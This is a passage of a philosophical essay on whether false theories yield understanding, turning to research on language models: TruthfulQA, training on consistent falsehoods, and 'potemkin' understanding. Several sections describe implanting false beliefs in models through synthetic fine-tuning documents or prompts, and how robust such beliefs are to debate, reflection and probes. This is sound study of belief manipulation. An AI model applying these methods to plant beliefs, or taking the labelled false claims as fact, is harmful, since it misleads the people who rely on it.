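Another approach requires a theory to be intelligible to the scientists who use it, rather than true. De Regt (2015) takes this view and treats understanding as a skill, the ability to use a theory to predict how things will behave. In *How false theories can yield genuine understanding*, de Regt and Gijsbers (2017) argue that the theory must also be effective, which means roughly that using it tends to produce correct predictions, practical successes or fruitful research. The phlogiston theory meets this requirement, but astrology and the theory that angels push the planets do not.

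Effectiveness describes Priestley's position well, since he could do so much with his theory. It is also a stricter test than it may seem, because a theory is effective only if it works when somebody acts on it. The nurse with the wrong cylinder therefore has no effective theory of breathing, however coherent the model's text was. When a false theory is effective, the reason is usually something it got right. Chemists could use phlogiston theory to smelt metals because oxygen really was moving, in the opposite direction to the supposed phlogiston. The two sides are therefore closer than they sound, though they still disagree about whether to say that Priestley understood why the candle died.

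### Understanding a theory and understanding the world

Priestley at least had what Wayne Riggs calls intelligibility and Grimm calls subjective understanding, which is a grasp of how a body of claims fits together, whether or not the claims are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a conspiracy theorist who has a coherent picture with a beginner who hasn't yet worked out how the same false claims connect. The theorist has achieved something the beginner has not, although neither understands the events. The encyclopedia also questions the term "subjective understanding", arguing that a false belief may feel just like knowledge to the person who has it, but calling it "subjective knowledge" would not be very informative.

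Understanding the phlogiston theory itself does require truths, but they are truths about the theory. A historian can understand it as well as Priestley did without believing any of it. She would misunderstand it if she thought that, according to the theory, metals gain phlogiston when they turn into a calx. In Greco's terms, the theory is the object of her understanding, whereas for Priestley it was a vehicle through which he tried to understand fire. A false theory can be as good an object of understanding as a true one, even if it is a poor vehicle.

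The person concerned may not be able to tell the difference. Zagzebski holds that anyone who understands something also understands that she does, but the man with the unplugged refrigerator had the same experience he would have had if he had been right. Kvanvig accepts that subjective understanding can satisfy a person's curiosity when she is deceived. Grimm replies that people want to make sense of the world, not merely to feel that they have. Most people who learned that they had been deceived would agree with him and start asking questions again.

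### An accurate book found by luck

Kvanvig describes a reader who happens to pick up an accurate book on the Comanche when most of the others are wrong. Unlike the phlogiston chemists' beliefs, hers are true as well as connected, but they are true only by luck. Kvanvig credits her with understanding even if she lacks knowledge.

Grimm thinks that whether luck rules out understanding depends on where the luck comes in. Suppose the book gives an explanation that Grimm made up: the Comanche lived by barter, barter makes people cunning, and cunning wins battles. If the author based this on a single case and happened to be right, he doesn't understand why the Comanche were dominant, and it is hard to see how his readers could. Grimm also imagines lightning striking a swamp and producing, by pure chance, an exact copy of an accurate history. He thinks its readers would understand the story, or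 perhaps some possible tribe, but not the actual Comanche.

An author's lack of understanding may not prevent readers from gaining it. In a well-known example, a creationist called Stella teaches evolution reliably without believing it, and her pupils may come to understand it although she arguably does not. But what she teaches comes from biologists who had good evidence, while the book from the swamp has no such source.

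Grimm thinks that if the author did careful research and only the other books are bad, the reader may understand the subject, but she may also know it. He borrows an example from John Hawthorne. Six children each pick a book at random, and only one of the books gives Vienna as the capital of Austria. People tend to say that the child who read "Vienna" knows the capital. This is less clear if that child has already believed twenty books of nonsense, and it is also less clear that a reader with the same history understands the Comanche. Grimm concludes that luck affects knowledge and understanding alike. Pritchard agrees about books from bad sources, but denies that the lucky reader of a good book has knowledge.

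Kvanvig and Grimm both appeal to what people would naturally say, which Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo tested in *Folk Attributions of Understanding*. They gave each of 154 adults one of four versions of Grimm's story about Becky, who sees a blacksmith hit a chestnut and concludes that the blow shattered it. Some participants rated whether she knew why the chestnut exploded, and others rated whether she understood why. Both ratings were high when the blow was the usual cause, and not significantly lower when it was the cause only this once. They fell to about the middle of the scale when Becky had eaten a hallucinogenic plant and by chance hallucinated exactly what was happening. They were lowest when her belief was false. The ratings for knowing and understanding did not differ significantly in any version, nor did they differ among 46 other people who answered both questions.

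These results count against Kvanvig's claim that luck affects knowledge and understanding differently, and against Grimm's view that Becky has neither. The researchers excluded 132 people who failed questions about the story, although including them did not change the pattern. Ordinary judgments may be mistaken, but the participants seem to have cared more about whether Becky's belief came from the blow itself than about whether she could easily have been wrong.

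Kvanvig's reader could also rely less on luck by reading the other books on the shelf. If their authors made their mistakes independently, the books will disagree with one another, and where two of them agree, they are probably right. If the authors all copied one popular mistake, the accurate book will disagree with all the others, and the more carefully she compares them, the less she will trust it.

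## What language models learn from consistent falsehoods

Language models are in much the same position as Kvanvig's reader, since they learn mainly from what people have written. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested how often models repeat popular errors. They wrote 817 questions, on subjects including health, law, finance and politics, that some people would get wrong because of a common misconception. People answered 94% of them truthfully, and the best model answered 58% truthfully. The largest models generally did worst, although larger models usually do better on language tasks. Lin and colleagues thought this would be expected if the models had learned the false answers from their training text. Many people have written that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, and a network that predicts their writing better should assign a higher probability to that answer.

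*New improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* compares newer models and reports that larger ones no longer do worse on the test, even among base models, whose only training is to predict text. Chat models, which have had further training, still scored substantially higher than base models of similar general ability. The paper revises the test because a flaw in its multiple-choice format could inflate scores, but models did about equally well on both versions, so it concludes that the older results are probably valid. It is less conclusive about how size affects the answers that models write freely.

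These scores don't show why a model repeats one misconception and avoids another. Nobody knows how often its training text contained each error or a correction of it, or whether the people who were wrong all made the same mistake.

### The same problem solved rightly and wrongly

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) removed this uncertainty by generating all the training text himself. Each body of text contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Every problem appeared twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. He trained small networks on this text alone, so they had no knowledge from other sources.

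In one version the errors were random. A wrong solution might simplify 6*x* + 15 − 4*x* to 2*x* + 11 instead of 2*x* + 15, and the next problem would contain an unrelated error. In the other version, all the wrong solutions to problems of one type followed the same false rule, such as *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*, which turns 3(2*x* + 5) into 6*x* + 5 instead of 6*x* + 15.

Researchers often measure a model's preference by comparing the probability it gives the correct solution with the probability it gives one wrong solution. Krestnikov points out that this favours the correct solution whenever the error can take several forms. Suppose there are four equally likely errors, and a network has learned only that half of all solutions are correct. It gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.125. The correct solution then wins every comparison by four to one, although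 the network has done nothing except copy frequencies. Krestnikov therefore counts every wrong solution that his program could have written:

share = *P*(correct) / [*P*(correct) + *P*(error 1) + *P*(error 2) + …]

In the example, this is 0.5 / (0.5 + 4 × 0.125), or 50%. Only a share above 50% shows a preference that frequencies cannot explain.

A network of 86 million parameters (adjustable numbers) modestly preferred correct solutions when the errors were random, giving them a share of 59.0%. By the usual comparison, it would have preferred the correct solution in 87.4% of cases. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, it showed no preference for correct solutions, which got a share of 48.8%. One explanation for the small shortfall from 50% is that the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to get higher probabilities. Among solutions of equal length,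 the share was 49.3%.

The same difference appeared when the networks wrote their own solutions. After training with random errors, the 86-million-parameter network solved 52.8% of 500 test problems, compared with 35.5% after training with the false rules.

The preference is not reliable in small networks. On the main set of problems, Krestnikov's three smaller networks gave the correct solution less than half the probability even against random errors, and the smallest gave it only 18.6%. Very small networks spread some of their probability over answers that never appeared in the text, which lowers the correct solution's share regardless of any preference. On a second set of problems, where each appeared with either a right or a wrong solution, a network with 12 million parameters already showed the preference, and at 86 million parameters it reached 59.4%.

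The effect of a consistent error depended on how common it was. When false solutions made up 60% of the text, the smallest network preferred them in 72% of pairs, and at 80% of the text it preferred them in 90%. Pairwise comparison is fair here because a single rule produces a single wrong answer. Random errors had to be much more common to have the same effect. With four random errors for every correct solution, a network that copied frequencies would give the correct solution a 20% share, but the 86-million-parameter network gave it 36.1%. Scattered errors do little to support one another, like the errors of C. I. Lewis's independent witnesses.

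### Errors that a network can predict

The correct solution did beat one false rule, which added a fixed amount to the first product in an arithmetic problem and left the rest of the working correct. The correct solution's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% in the smallest network. Krestnikov has no tested explanation. One guess is that the correct multiplications later in the same solutions counted against the rule.

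He also tested whether a network treats an error differently when it can predict the error. He used networks of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters and a table of ten amounts to add to the correct product. Suppose the table adds 4 whenever a certain number in the problem ends in 3. The wrong answer to 23 × 7 is then always 165 instead of 161, and a network can learn to predict the error from one digit. In other versions, the amount depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, or on all the numbers in the problem, which no network learned.

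| How the text's wrong answer was chosen | Correct answer's share, 474 million parameters |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| By all the numbers in the problem | 54.8% |
| By three digits | 48.8% |
| By two digits | 49.2% |
| By one digit | 43.4% |

The correct answer's share was smaller when the pattern was easier to learn. Its overall share fell below half because the networks also gave probability to other errors. Against the particular error that the text used, the correct answer still had 65.1%, so the drop does not mean that the networks came to prefer the false answer. They may have become less sure of the right one. The test suggests that a false answer loses its disadvantage once it follows from the problem by a rule, as true answers do.

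Krestnikov then tested a swap similar to that of "oxygen" and "nitrogen" on 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. He replaced names consistently, so that "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo", and trained networks on an equal mixture of original and altered text. They preferred the original paragraph in 46% to 49% of pairs, about what chance would produce. This was an easier test than a swap that affects every sentence, because the networks were also trained on the originals, but they still did not favour the true version. When he replaced each name at random, they preferred the original about 70% of the time. He draws no conclusion from that figure, because a network that only copied frequencies would have preferred the original in nearly every pair.

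In an earlier version of the paper, Krestnikov argued that networks favour true answers because truth is easier to compress. One correct rule covers thousands of problems, while random errors must be stored one at a time. His main evidence was that the networks' success in pairwise comparisons rose from 47% to 79% when he added a second false rule and chose between the two false rules at random. But the correct answer's share of the probability hardly changed, going from 47.9% to 47.8%. The success rate rose because the networks divided the same probability between two wrong answers. Making a false rule longer, with up to 64 stored amounts, did not raise the correct answer's share either. He withdrew the claims that the preference for truth grows with the complexity of the false system, that consistent errors are actively preferred, and that the effect appears in networks of every size.

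The remaining effect is small and was found in one family of mathematical texts, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. His result bears on the hope that learning to predict text might itself steer a network towards the truth. In these experiments it did so only a little, and mostly when the falsehoods had no pattern.

### A world where cakes bake at 450°F

Unlike Krestnikov's networks, a commercial model has read so much that most new falsehoods will conflict with something it has learned. To see how much this matters, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, taught false claims to Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model with 70 billion parameters. For each claim, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, including its causes and consequences. They had another model turn this description into 40,000 documents, including textbook passages,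 news articles and academic papers, and fine-tuned Llama on these together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

Slocum and colleagues did this for 24 false claims of four kinds. Five were about events after the model's training data ended, such as the rapid defeat of the December 2024 uprising in Syria. Five were about earlier events that the data did cover, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down the LIV tour. Five were technical claims that sound plausible, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The researchers call the other nine egregious. These include the claims that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square and that some angry honeybees break the sound barrier.

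Another egregious claim was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of 350°F. A model could learn to repeat this without connecting it to anything, so Slocum and colleagues measured what they call belief depth, the extent to which the model treats the claim like facts from its original training. "Belief" here means measurable behaviour and internal states, and need not involve experience.

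Their first measure was generality, or whether the model used the false claim in tasks that didn't mention it. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, recommend safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. The claim affects the last answer only indirectly, since hotter ovens may wear out sooner and cost more to maintain. The fine-tuned models generally used their false claims in tasks like these, though less reliably when the claim was egregious. An editing method that changed the stored link between two concepts did poorly, even though the researchers broke each description into many single-sentence edits.

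The variety of the documents made a large difference. When Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned the model on paraphrases of the original description, it did much worse on indirect questions than when they used the same number of more varied documents, though about as well on direct ones. The model learned to use the claim in bakery budgets and software when the documents were more varied. The model trained on paraphrases resembles Feynman's students by the bay. The difference between repeating a claim and using it therefore appears even when the claim is false.

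The second measure was robustness. The researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on a false claim and should answer from first principles. They also showed it a passage based on the claim and asked it to find the error, and they had another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, argue against the claim for four turns. The fine-tuned models held to most of the claims throughout and often tried to persuade Claude of them, but they gave up some of the egregious ones.

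More time to think made little difference. The researchers tested this on six claims, including the one about the cake, using Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In one example, the model wrote that 350°F was common advice, considered both temperatures and still chose 450°F. The models changed position during their reasoning in at most 10% of cases. The researchers suggest this was because training had never rewarded them for questioning firmly held beliefs.

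For the third measure, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside the network, to separate true statements from false ones. After the model was fine-tuned, the probe mostly classified the new claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false, except for the most egregious claims. A stricter probe, tested on a smaller model, could tell most of the implanted falsehoods from truths, but missed all five claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The model may still have believed the falsehoods this probe caught, since the probe may have picked up quirks of the synthetic documents, which described things as surprising unusually often.

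### Why gravity was harder to change

The false claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law also affected the model's estimates on distant topics, such as how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But the model used the law to solve physics problems and then correctly identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text that contained it.

The false law of gravity conflicts with many other facts in the training data. Saturn is about nine and a half times as far from the sun as the earth is, and takes 29 years to go round it. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance, a planet's year would grow with the square of its distance, and Saturn's would last about 90 of ours. Slocum and colleagues foresaw this kind of difficulty, and wrote such detailed descriptions partly to settle questions like whether an inverse-cube law would change the length of the year. The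 false claim about cake is easier to reconcile with the rest of the data. A baker who says 450°F contradicts a lot of recipes, but the documents could explain the higher temperature by the crust or the rise, and the change has few consequences outside baking.

The contrast needs care, because Slocum and colleagues graded both claims as egregious. They also found that the probability of the model giving the false answer before fine-tuning accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well claims took hold. That result fits two explanations. The model might resist the inverse-cube law because so much of what it knows about planets depends on the inverse-square law, or only because it has read the words "inverse square" so many times.

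Krestnikov's work hints that connections matter independently of repetition. When he added checks that tied the corrupted problems to other kinds of mathematics, the smallest networks preferred the correct solution in 70.9% of pairs, compared with 47.2% without the checks. At 86 million parameters, the figures were 60.5% and 51.4%. But he measured this only by pairwise comparison, which he had shown to be unreliable, and he did not interpret how the results changed with network size.

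Another objection is that a fine-tuned model may be playing a part. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that researchers cannot assume a model believes what they fine-tuned it to say, and that establishing this is about as hard as for any other model. Slocum and colleagues compared their fine-tuned models with one they had openly told to pretend. The pretending model gave the false answer to ordinary questions but mostly dropped it when told to examine its own reasoning. It also gave the false answer much less often where that would cause real harm, while the fine-tuned models usually kept to theirs if the claim was reasonably plausible. The fine-tuned models therefore weren't pretending in the ordinary way, but if a model never stopped playing a part, that would be hard to tell from belief.

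The cake model has something very like the phlogiston chemist's grasp of his theory. It can draw conclusions from the claim, defend it and apply it to new cases, and these abilities make up much of Hills's list. Anyone who thinks that understanding is factive will say that the model does not understand why professionals bake as they do, because its claim about how they bake is false. On that view, these behavioural tests could not reveal the defect unless the tester also compared the model's answers with what real bakers do.

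### False facts placed in the prompt

A model can be given a falsehood in its prompt instead of its training data. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make one model accept any claim in a marked part of its prompt. An untrained model will often accept such a claim, but it usually mentions that the claim came from the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger counted a response as showing belief only if it acted on the claim without mentioning the prompt.

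They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many invented claims, placing each claim in the prompt before the documents that assumed it, and then tested it on claims it had never seen. On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. When the prompt gave 1995 as the year Bill Gates founded Apple, the model calculated that the company was 28 years old in 2023. A model from another family, OLMo-2-7B, accepted that the *Titanic* had sunk near Hawaii after hitting a whale, and concluded that more of the passengers would have been Hawaiian or Asian. The models had learned a general ability to take a claim as given and work out what else would be true.

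The resulting beliefs were shallower than those from fine-tuning on a single claim. On indirect questions and rough estimates, the model came close to one trained on thousands of documents about that claim, but it abandoned the claim more often when a user said that reliable sources disagreed. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90% of the claims, but at most 20% of the time without mentioning the prompt, so it was mostly following the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger also used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen3-8B for not mentioning the prompt. This raised the belief rate, but they point out that the model may only have learned to stop mentioning its source.

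Fine-tuning on a single false claim damaged a model's ability to tell real things from invented ones, such as a made-up mineral or river, even though its scores on standard tests stayed about the same. The model that received its false claims in the prompt kept most of that ability. Perhaps a model can reason more safely from a falsehood that is marked as separate from everything else the model has learned.

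### What a model ignores

Slocum and colleagues found that, apart from prior knowledge, most things that would make a careful reader suspicious had little effect on what the model learned. It learned the claims about equally well whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. When asked about the documents, the original Llama rated most of them as obviously machine-written, yet training on them still changed its answers. Putting a notice at the top of every document to say that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false weakened the egregious beliefs but had almost no effect on the others.

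Consistency did matter. When the researchers revised a set of careless documents to agree with one another and state the claim more directly, belief in the claim rose substantially. Making the documents more realistic raised it much less. A person who noticed that thousands of documents told the same unlikely story might suspect a common author, but during training each document adjusts the network a little further in the same direction. The prediction penalty does not depend on whether the documents are independent.

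One kind of warning did prevent the model from learning the claims as facts. The researchers rewrote the material as conversations, and in each one they told the model that the claims were false and that it must pretend otherwise. When they later removed the instruction, the false beliefs were gone. The model could apparently learn the answers as part of a pretense, but this required an explicit instruction to pretend, which ordinary false text does not contain.

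### Checking against something else

Pointing out a contradiction to a fine-tuned model usually failed to make it give up the implanted claim. When Slocum and colleagues presented facts that were inconsistent with the claims, the models often replied that the matter required a "nuanced understanding" and accepted both. A phlogiston chemist might have done the same, since someone who notices a conflict can still keep a theory by adding another assumption, as Kirwan did with his fixed air.

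The researchers staged a web search in which the model appeared to look up the question and find a detailed account of the true facts. This substantially reduced belief in the false claims. It worked much better than telling the models to examine their beliefs or arguing with them, and better than putting the same account in the instructions that set up a conversation. So a model that can search the web need not keep believing a falsehood from training, at least while the correct page is in its context.

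But when the staged search returned the false account, the original model, which had never been fine-tuned on it, largely accepted that instead. For most kinds of claim, false pages misled the original model about as often as true pages corrected the fine-tuned ones. The models were deferring to whatever the search returned. A search therefore helps only as far as the pages are right, and if they share an error with the training text, they will confirm the model's mistake.

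A user's report may influence a model less than a page of text would. In an example from Sutradhar and Roger, the prompt gave 1998 as the year Netflix was founded (it was 1997). The user twice said the claim was wrong, the second time adding that authoritative references stated the opposite, and both times the model answered that the claim was accurate. The user never produced the references or gave the right year, so there was little evidence against the claim. A person might reasonably have asked to see the references.

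Calculation is a more independent check than a second document. Krestnikov's false rule turns 3(2*x* + 5) − 4*x* into 2*x* + 5. If *x* is 1, the original expression equals 3 × 7 − 4, or 17, but the answer equals 7. Trying a single number shows that the rule is wrong, however many solutions have used it. Krestnikov graded his networks' solutions with SymPy, a program that does algebra exactly, but the networks never saw the results. If the grades had counted in training, as they do in reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, consistency would no longer have protected the false rule. A Lean proof checker is useful for the same reason, since it would reject a mistaken proof even if a million texts repeated it.

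A program can't use algebra to check what oven temperature a cake needs. Someone has to bake a cake at 450°F and look at it, or at least put a thermometer in a working baker's oven. Neither Slocum and colleagues nor Sutradhar and Roger let a model run such a test, so their results show how models respond to reports of evidence, which can be false, and not to measurements of their own. Measurements can also mislead, as the slow clock does, but a thermometer that reads too high would agree with a false cookbook only by coincidence, and whether a cake burns doesn't depend on what anyone has written about cakes.

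## Stating a concept and using it

Physics teachers have found that students who can state a law and calculate with it often fail simple questions about what it means, as Feynman's students did with Brewster's law. In 1992 David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test on force and motion that requires no calculation. Its wrong answers are beliefs that students commonly hold. One question describes a heavy truck colliding with a small car. According to Newton's third law, they push on each other equally hard, but many students who know the law answer that the truck pushes harder.

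In 1998 Richard Hake compared results on such tests for 6,542 students in 62 introductory courses. He measured how much of the possible improvement each class made, so a class that rose from 40% to 55% gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 0.25. The 14 courses with traditional teaching had an average gain of 0.23. The other 48, where students spent much of their time discussing problems and getting immediate feedback, had an average gain of 0.48.

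Eric Mazur, a physicist at Harvard, gave the test to his own students, expecting them to find it easy. One student asked whether to answer as Mazur had taught them or according to the way they thought about these things. Mazur then put pairs of questions on the same topic in an examination. In one pair, students had to calculate a current and a voltage in a circuit with several resistors, and to say what happens in a circuit with three identical bulbs in a row when someone closes a switch that lets the current bypass the third bulb. The third bulb goes out and the other two get brighter, because the current now passes through two bulbs instead of three and rises by half. Although this takes almost no arithmetic, 39% of the students did substantially worse on the bulbs than on the calculation, and only 9% did the opposite. Some got full marks for the calculation and none for the bulbs.

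### Why a short examination can work

Students tend to make the same mistakes. Many believe that the truck pushes harder than the car, and nobody believes this only in arbitrary cases, so an examiner can expose the mistake with one question instead of testing every case. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, turn this observation into a theory of when examinations work.

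Let *X* be all the pieces of text that bear on a concept. For the haiku, a poem with three lines of five, seven and five syllables, *X* includes every poem that might be a haiku and every definition that someone might offer. An interpretation is a function *f* that assigns 1 to each item in *X* that it counts as valid and 0 to each of the others. One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. *F*<sub>h</sub> is the set of interpretations that a person might have, including all the human misunderstandings. A keystone is a minimal set of items *S* such that, for any *f* in *F*<sub>h</sub>,

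if *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

In other words, a person who gets everything in the keystone right must have understood the concept.

Suppose people misunderstand haiku in only two ways. Some think the middle line has eight syllables, and others accept any poem of three lines. A single poem with lines of five, eight and five syllables is then a keystone, because both groups will call it a haiku and only someone who understands the concept will reject it.

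But a model might interpret a concept in a way that no person would. For example, it might accept poems of five, seven and five syllables only if they contain no numerals. It would pass this one-question examination but reject a good haiku that mentions "7 crows". Mancoridis and colleagues call an item like that haiku a potemkin, after the Potemkin villages, which were supposedly façades with no houses behind them. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone correctly but interprets the concept wrongly.

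If *F*<sub>l</sub> is the set of interpretations that language models might have, keystones are a valid test of models when *F*<sub>l</sub> = *F*<sub>h</sub>. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that examinations written for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. This condition is stricter than necessary, because an examination fails only if some wrong interpretation in *F*<sub>l</sub> agrees with the right one on the whole keystone. A strange misunderstanding does no harm if the examination exposes it, as the poem above would expose a model whose rule for the middle line was an even number of syllables. In practice the difference is small, because teachers have spent decades learning how students go wrong and nobody has a comparable list for models.

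In the paper's leading example, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When the researchers asked it to write text in that scheme, it chose words that did not rhyme, though it recognised this when they asked whether the words rhymed. GPT-4o evidently had the information it needed about these words, even if rhyme may be awkward for a model that receives words as numbers and never hears them. A person who could explain the scheme and recognise that the words did not rhyme would be very unlikely to write those lines.

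### Thirty-two concepts

To find out how common such failures are, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques such as the haiku and the paradox, nine came from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, and eleven were psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. The researchers treated a correct definition as the keystone, and the models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time.

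The models then had to use each concept in three ways. In classification, they judged whether something was an example of it. In generation, they wrote an example that met extra conditions, such as being about friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity". In editing, they changed something so that it became an example or stopped being one, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

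The potemkin rate is the proportion of these questions that a model got wrong when it had defined the concept correctly. The overall rates were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing, but the classification rate is on a different scale. A model that guesses will get half of the yes-or-no classification questions wrong, so the researchers doubled that error rate to make 1 stand for guessing. The models misclassified about 28% of the examples. The figures for generation and editing are ordinary error rates, because a model that guesses is unlikely to get half of those tasks right.

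One critic of the paper halved all three rates, which understates the failures in generation and editing by half. The results for individual subjects confirm that this is a mistake. Each model wrote one example for each of the nine game theory concepts, and GPT-4o's potemkin rate was 0.78, or seven failures out of nine. Halving the rate would mean three and a half failures, which is impossible.

This table gives ordinary error rates for each subject, with the seven models weighted equally. The last row gives the paper's overall figures, with the classification figure halved.

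| Subject | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |
| Overall | 28% | 40% | 40% |

### Whether the models contradict themselves

A model that gets examples wrong may have a consistent but mistaken idea of the concept, like a person who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables, or it may have no settled idea. To distinguish the two, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. They then asked each model, in separate queries, whether each item it had written was an example.

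GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 30%. In game theory, Claude's answers conflicted 52% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. The paper reports these figures doubled, too. Such results don't fit the framework well, because an interpretation gives each item only one verdict. A model that classifies a poem as a haiku in one conversation but not in the next has no interpretation in that sense.

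Models that reason at length before answering mostly did much better. OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 contradicted themselves in no more than 2% of cases. The paper attributes potemkins partly to incoherence, but incoherence can't explain much of what R1 did, since R1 still failed 52% of its editing tasks. Editing may be harder than judging one's own examples. R1 may also have had some ideas that were consistent but wrong, like the phlogiston theory, and asking it to check its own work would not have revealed them.

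In another test, Mancoridis and colleagues started with questions that a model had answered correctly in MMLU, a large multiple-choice examination. For each one, the model wrote five related questions, answered them, and then graded its answers. It also graded versions of the answers to which it had deliberately added a subtle error. About 31% of the time, the grade didn't match whether the model had meant the answer to be correct. In one case, Claude correctly stated that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and marked the answer wrong.

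The researchers describe this rate as a lower bound on potemkins. If the model rejects its own bad answer, it misunderstood the concept when it answered, and if it rejects a good one, it misunderstood the concept when it graded. The rate also misses cases where the model gives a bad answer and then accepts it. But the argument assumes that every disagreement comes from misunderstanding the concept. A person who misses a subtle error in her own essay may only have proofread carelessly, and the researchers instructed the model to reject an answer for any flaw in its reasoning.

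### People who define what they cannot use

Mancoridis and colleagues write that we trust anyone who can clearly define a haiku to have understood it, and they show language models making errors that a person who understood the concept would not make. However, they did not give their tasks to people. Trusting a clear definition is reasonable for the haiku but much less so for Newton's third law, which many students can state while believing that a truck pushes harder on the car it hits than the car pushes back.

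This objection doesn't refute the framework. If people can memorise a definition without understanding it, the definition isn't a keystone, and the examiner needs better questions. But the experiment used a single definition as the keystone for each concept. Its results show that the models were much better at defining concepts than at using them, but without human scores they can't show how much larger that gap is than in people. The researchers tried to meet part of this objection by also requiring some correct classifications before crediting a model with passing the keystone. Models that passed this harder test did only modestly better on ten further questions.

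Human scores would be most useful for the task of generating examples in game theory, where the models did worst. A model might have to invent a game with three actions for each player, exactly four Pareto-optimal outcomes and no number used twice. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no player could do better without another doing worse. An economics student who can define the term perfectly might well make a mistake in inventing such a game, especially without rough work, and nobody would then doubt that she knew what the term meant.

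The labels for psychological biases are also open to doubt. The researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and hired experts through a freelance website to say which biases each post contained. Three experts judged each case, and the majority view became the label. In one post, a 19-year-old worries because his girlfriend is secretive and always turns her phone away from him. Competent people could disagree about whether he shows "naive cynicism", the tendency to assume that others are more selfish than oneself, or has noticed a real problem.

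But leaving out the biases would not improve the models' results much. Their error rate in classification would fall, since they agreed with the experts least often on the biases, but their error rate in generation would rise well above 40%. In editing, 630 of the 791 answers came from game theory, where a program checked them without relying on anyone's opinion. The evidence for a gap between defining a concept and using it is therefore fairly good, at least for these models. The evidence that the gap is unlike anything in people consists mostly of striking examples such as the failed rhyme.

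### Newer models and other gaps

All seven models were available by early 2025, and any results from repeating the tests on 2026 models are not widely known. The old rates may no longer hold, since a system that can prove new theorems about the zeros of the zeta function can presumably write down a three-by-three game.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar gap in reasoning about other people's minds. Suppose a story mentions that the milk in a sealed carton has gone sour, and that a shopper puts the carton in her basket. A model may correctly say that she doesn't know the milk is sour, but then predict that she will complain to the manager before she opens it. On SimpleToM, a set of questions of roughly this kind, models were between 21.0 and 71.9 percentage points better at recognising what a character knew than at using it to predict or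 judge behaviour. A Llama model had the largest gap, scoring 99.4% on the first task and 27.5% on the second.

The gap was much smaller on other tests. It never exceeded 8.5 points on OpenToM, and on a third test a Qwen model scored 7.3 points higher on the applied questions than on the direct ones. The paper also reports ways to recover part of the loss on SimpleToM, so the models had some ability they were not using. A 72-point gap on one test and almost none on another suggest that the form of the question matters a great deal.

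A failure can also look like a missing concept when it has another cause. In what researchers call the reversal curse, a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" fails to learn that B is A. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that models reverse such facts easily when the facts are in the prompt, so the failure comes from how training stores the facts, not from a failure to understand identity. They include potemkins in a wider pattern, in which models have a nearly human mastery of the form of language and a real but uneven ability to use what they understand. This seems more accurate than saying that models only appear to understand, since even the models in the potemkin experiment classified nearly three-quarters of the examples correctly.

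### Judging answers and listing them

Developers increasingly use language models to write the answer keys and tests they use to train and grade other models. A model that can tell whether an answer is right may still be poorly suited to this job. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* that such a model is often much worse at producing the right answers than at recognising them.

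In their simplest task, a model saw a list of 15 words and a rule, such as that a word must contain a double letter. It either judged the words one at a time or listed all those that fitted. The researchers scored both with a measure called F1, which for a list is

F1 = 2 × (correct words listed) / (words listed + words that belong on the list).

If five words belong and a model lists four, three of them correctly, it scores 6/9, or 0.67. A perfect list scores 1. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, scores rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing, so the gap between the two tasks hardly narrowed.

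The same models could also write the rule as a short computer program. When run on the list, the program scored about 0.99, well above what the models achieved by judging the words themselves. They could therefore state a rule better than they could apply it, as in the potemkin experiment. Unlike that experiment, this task has an exact answer, so no expert has to judge whether a Reddit user is being cynical.

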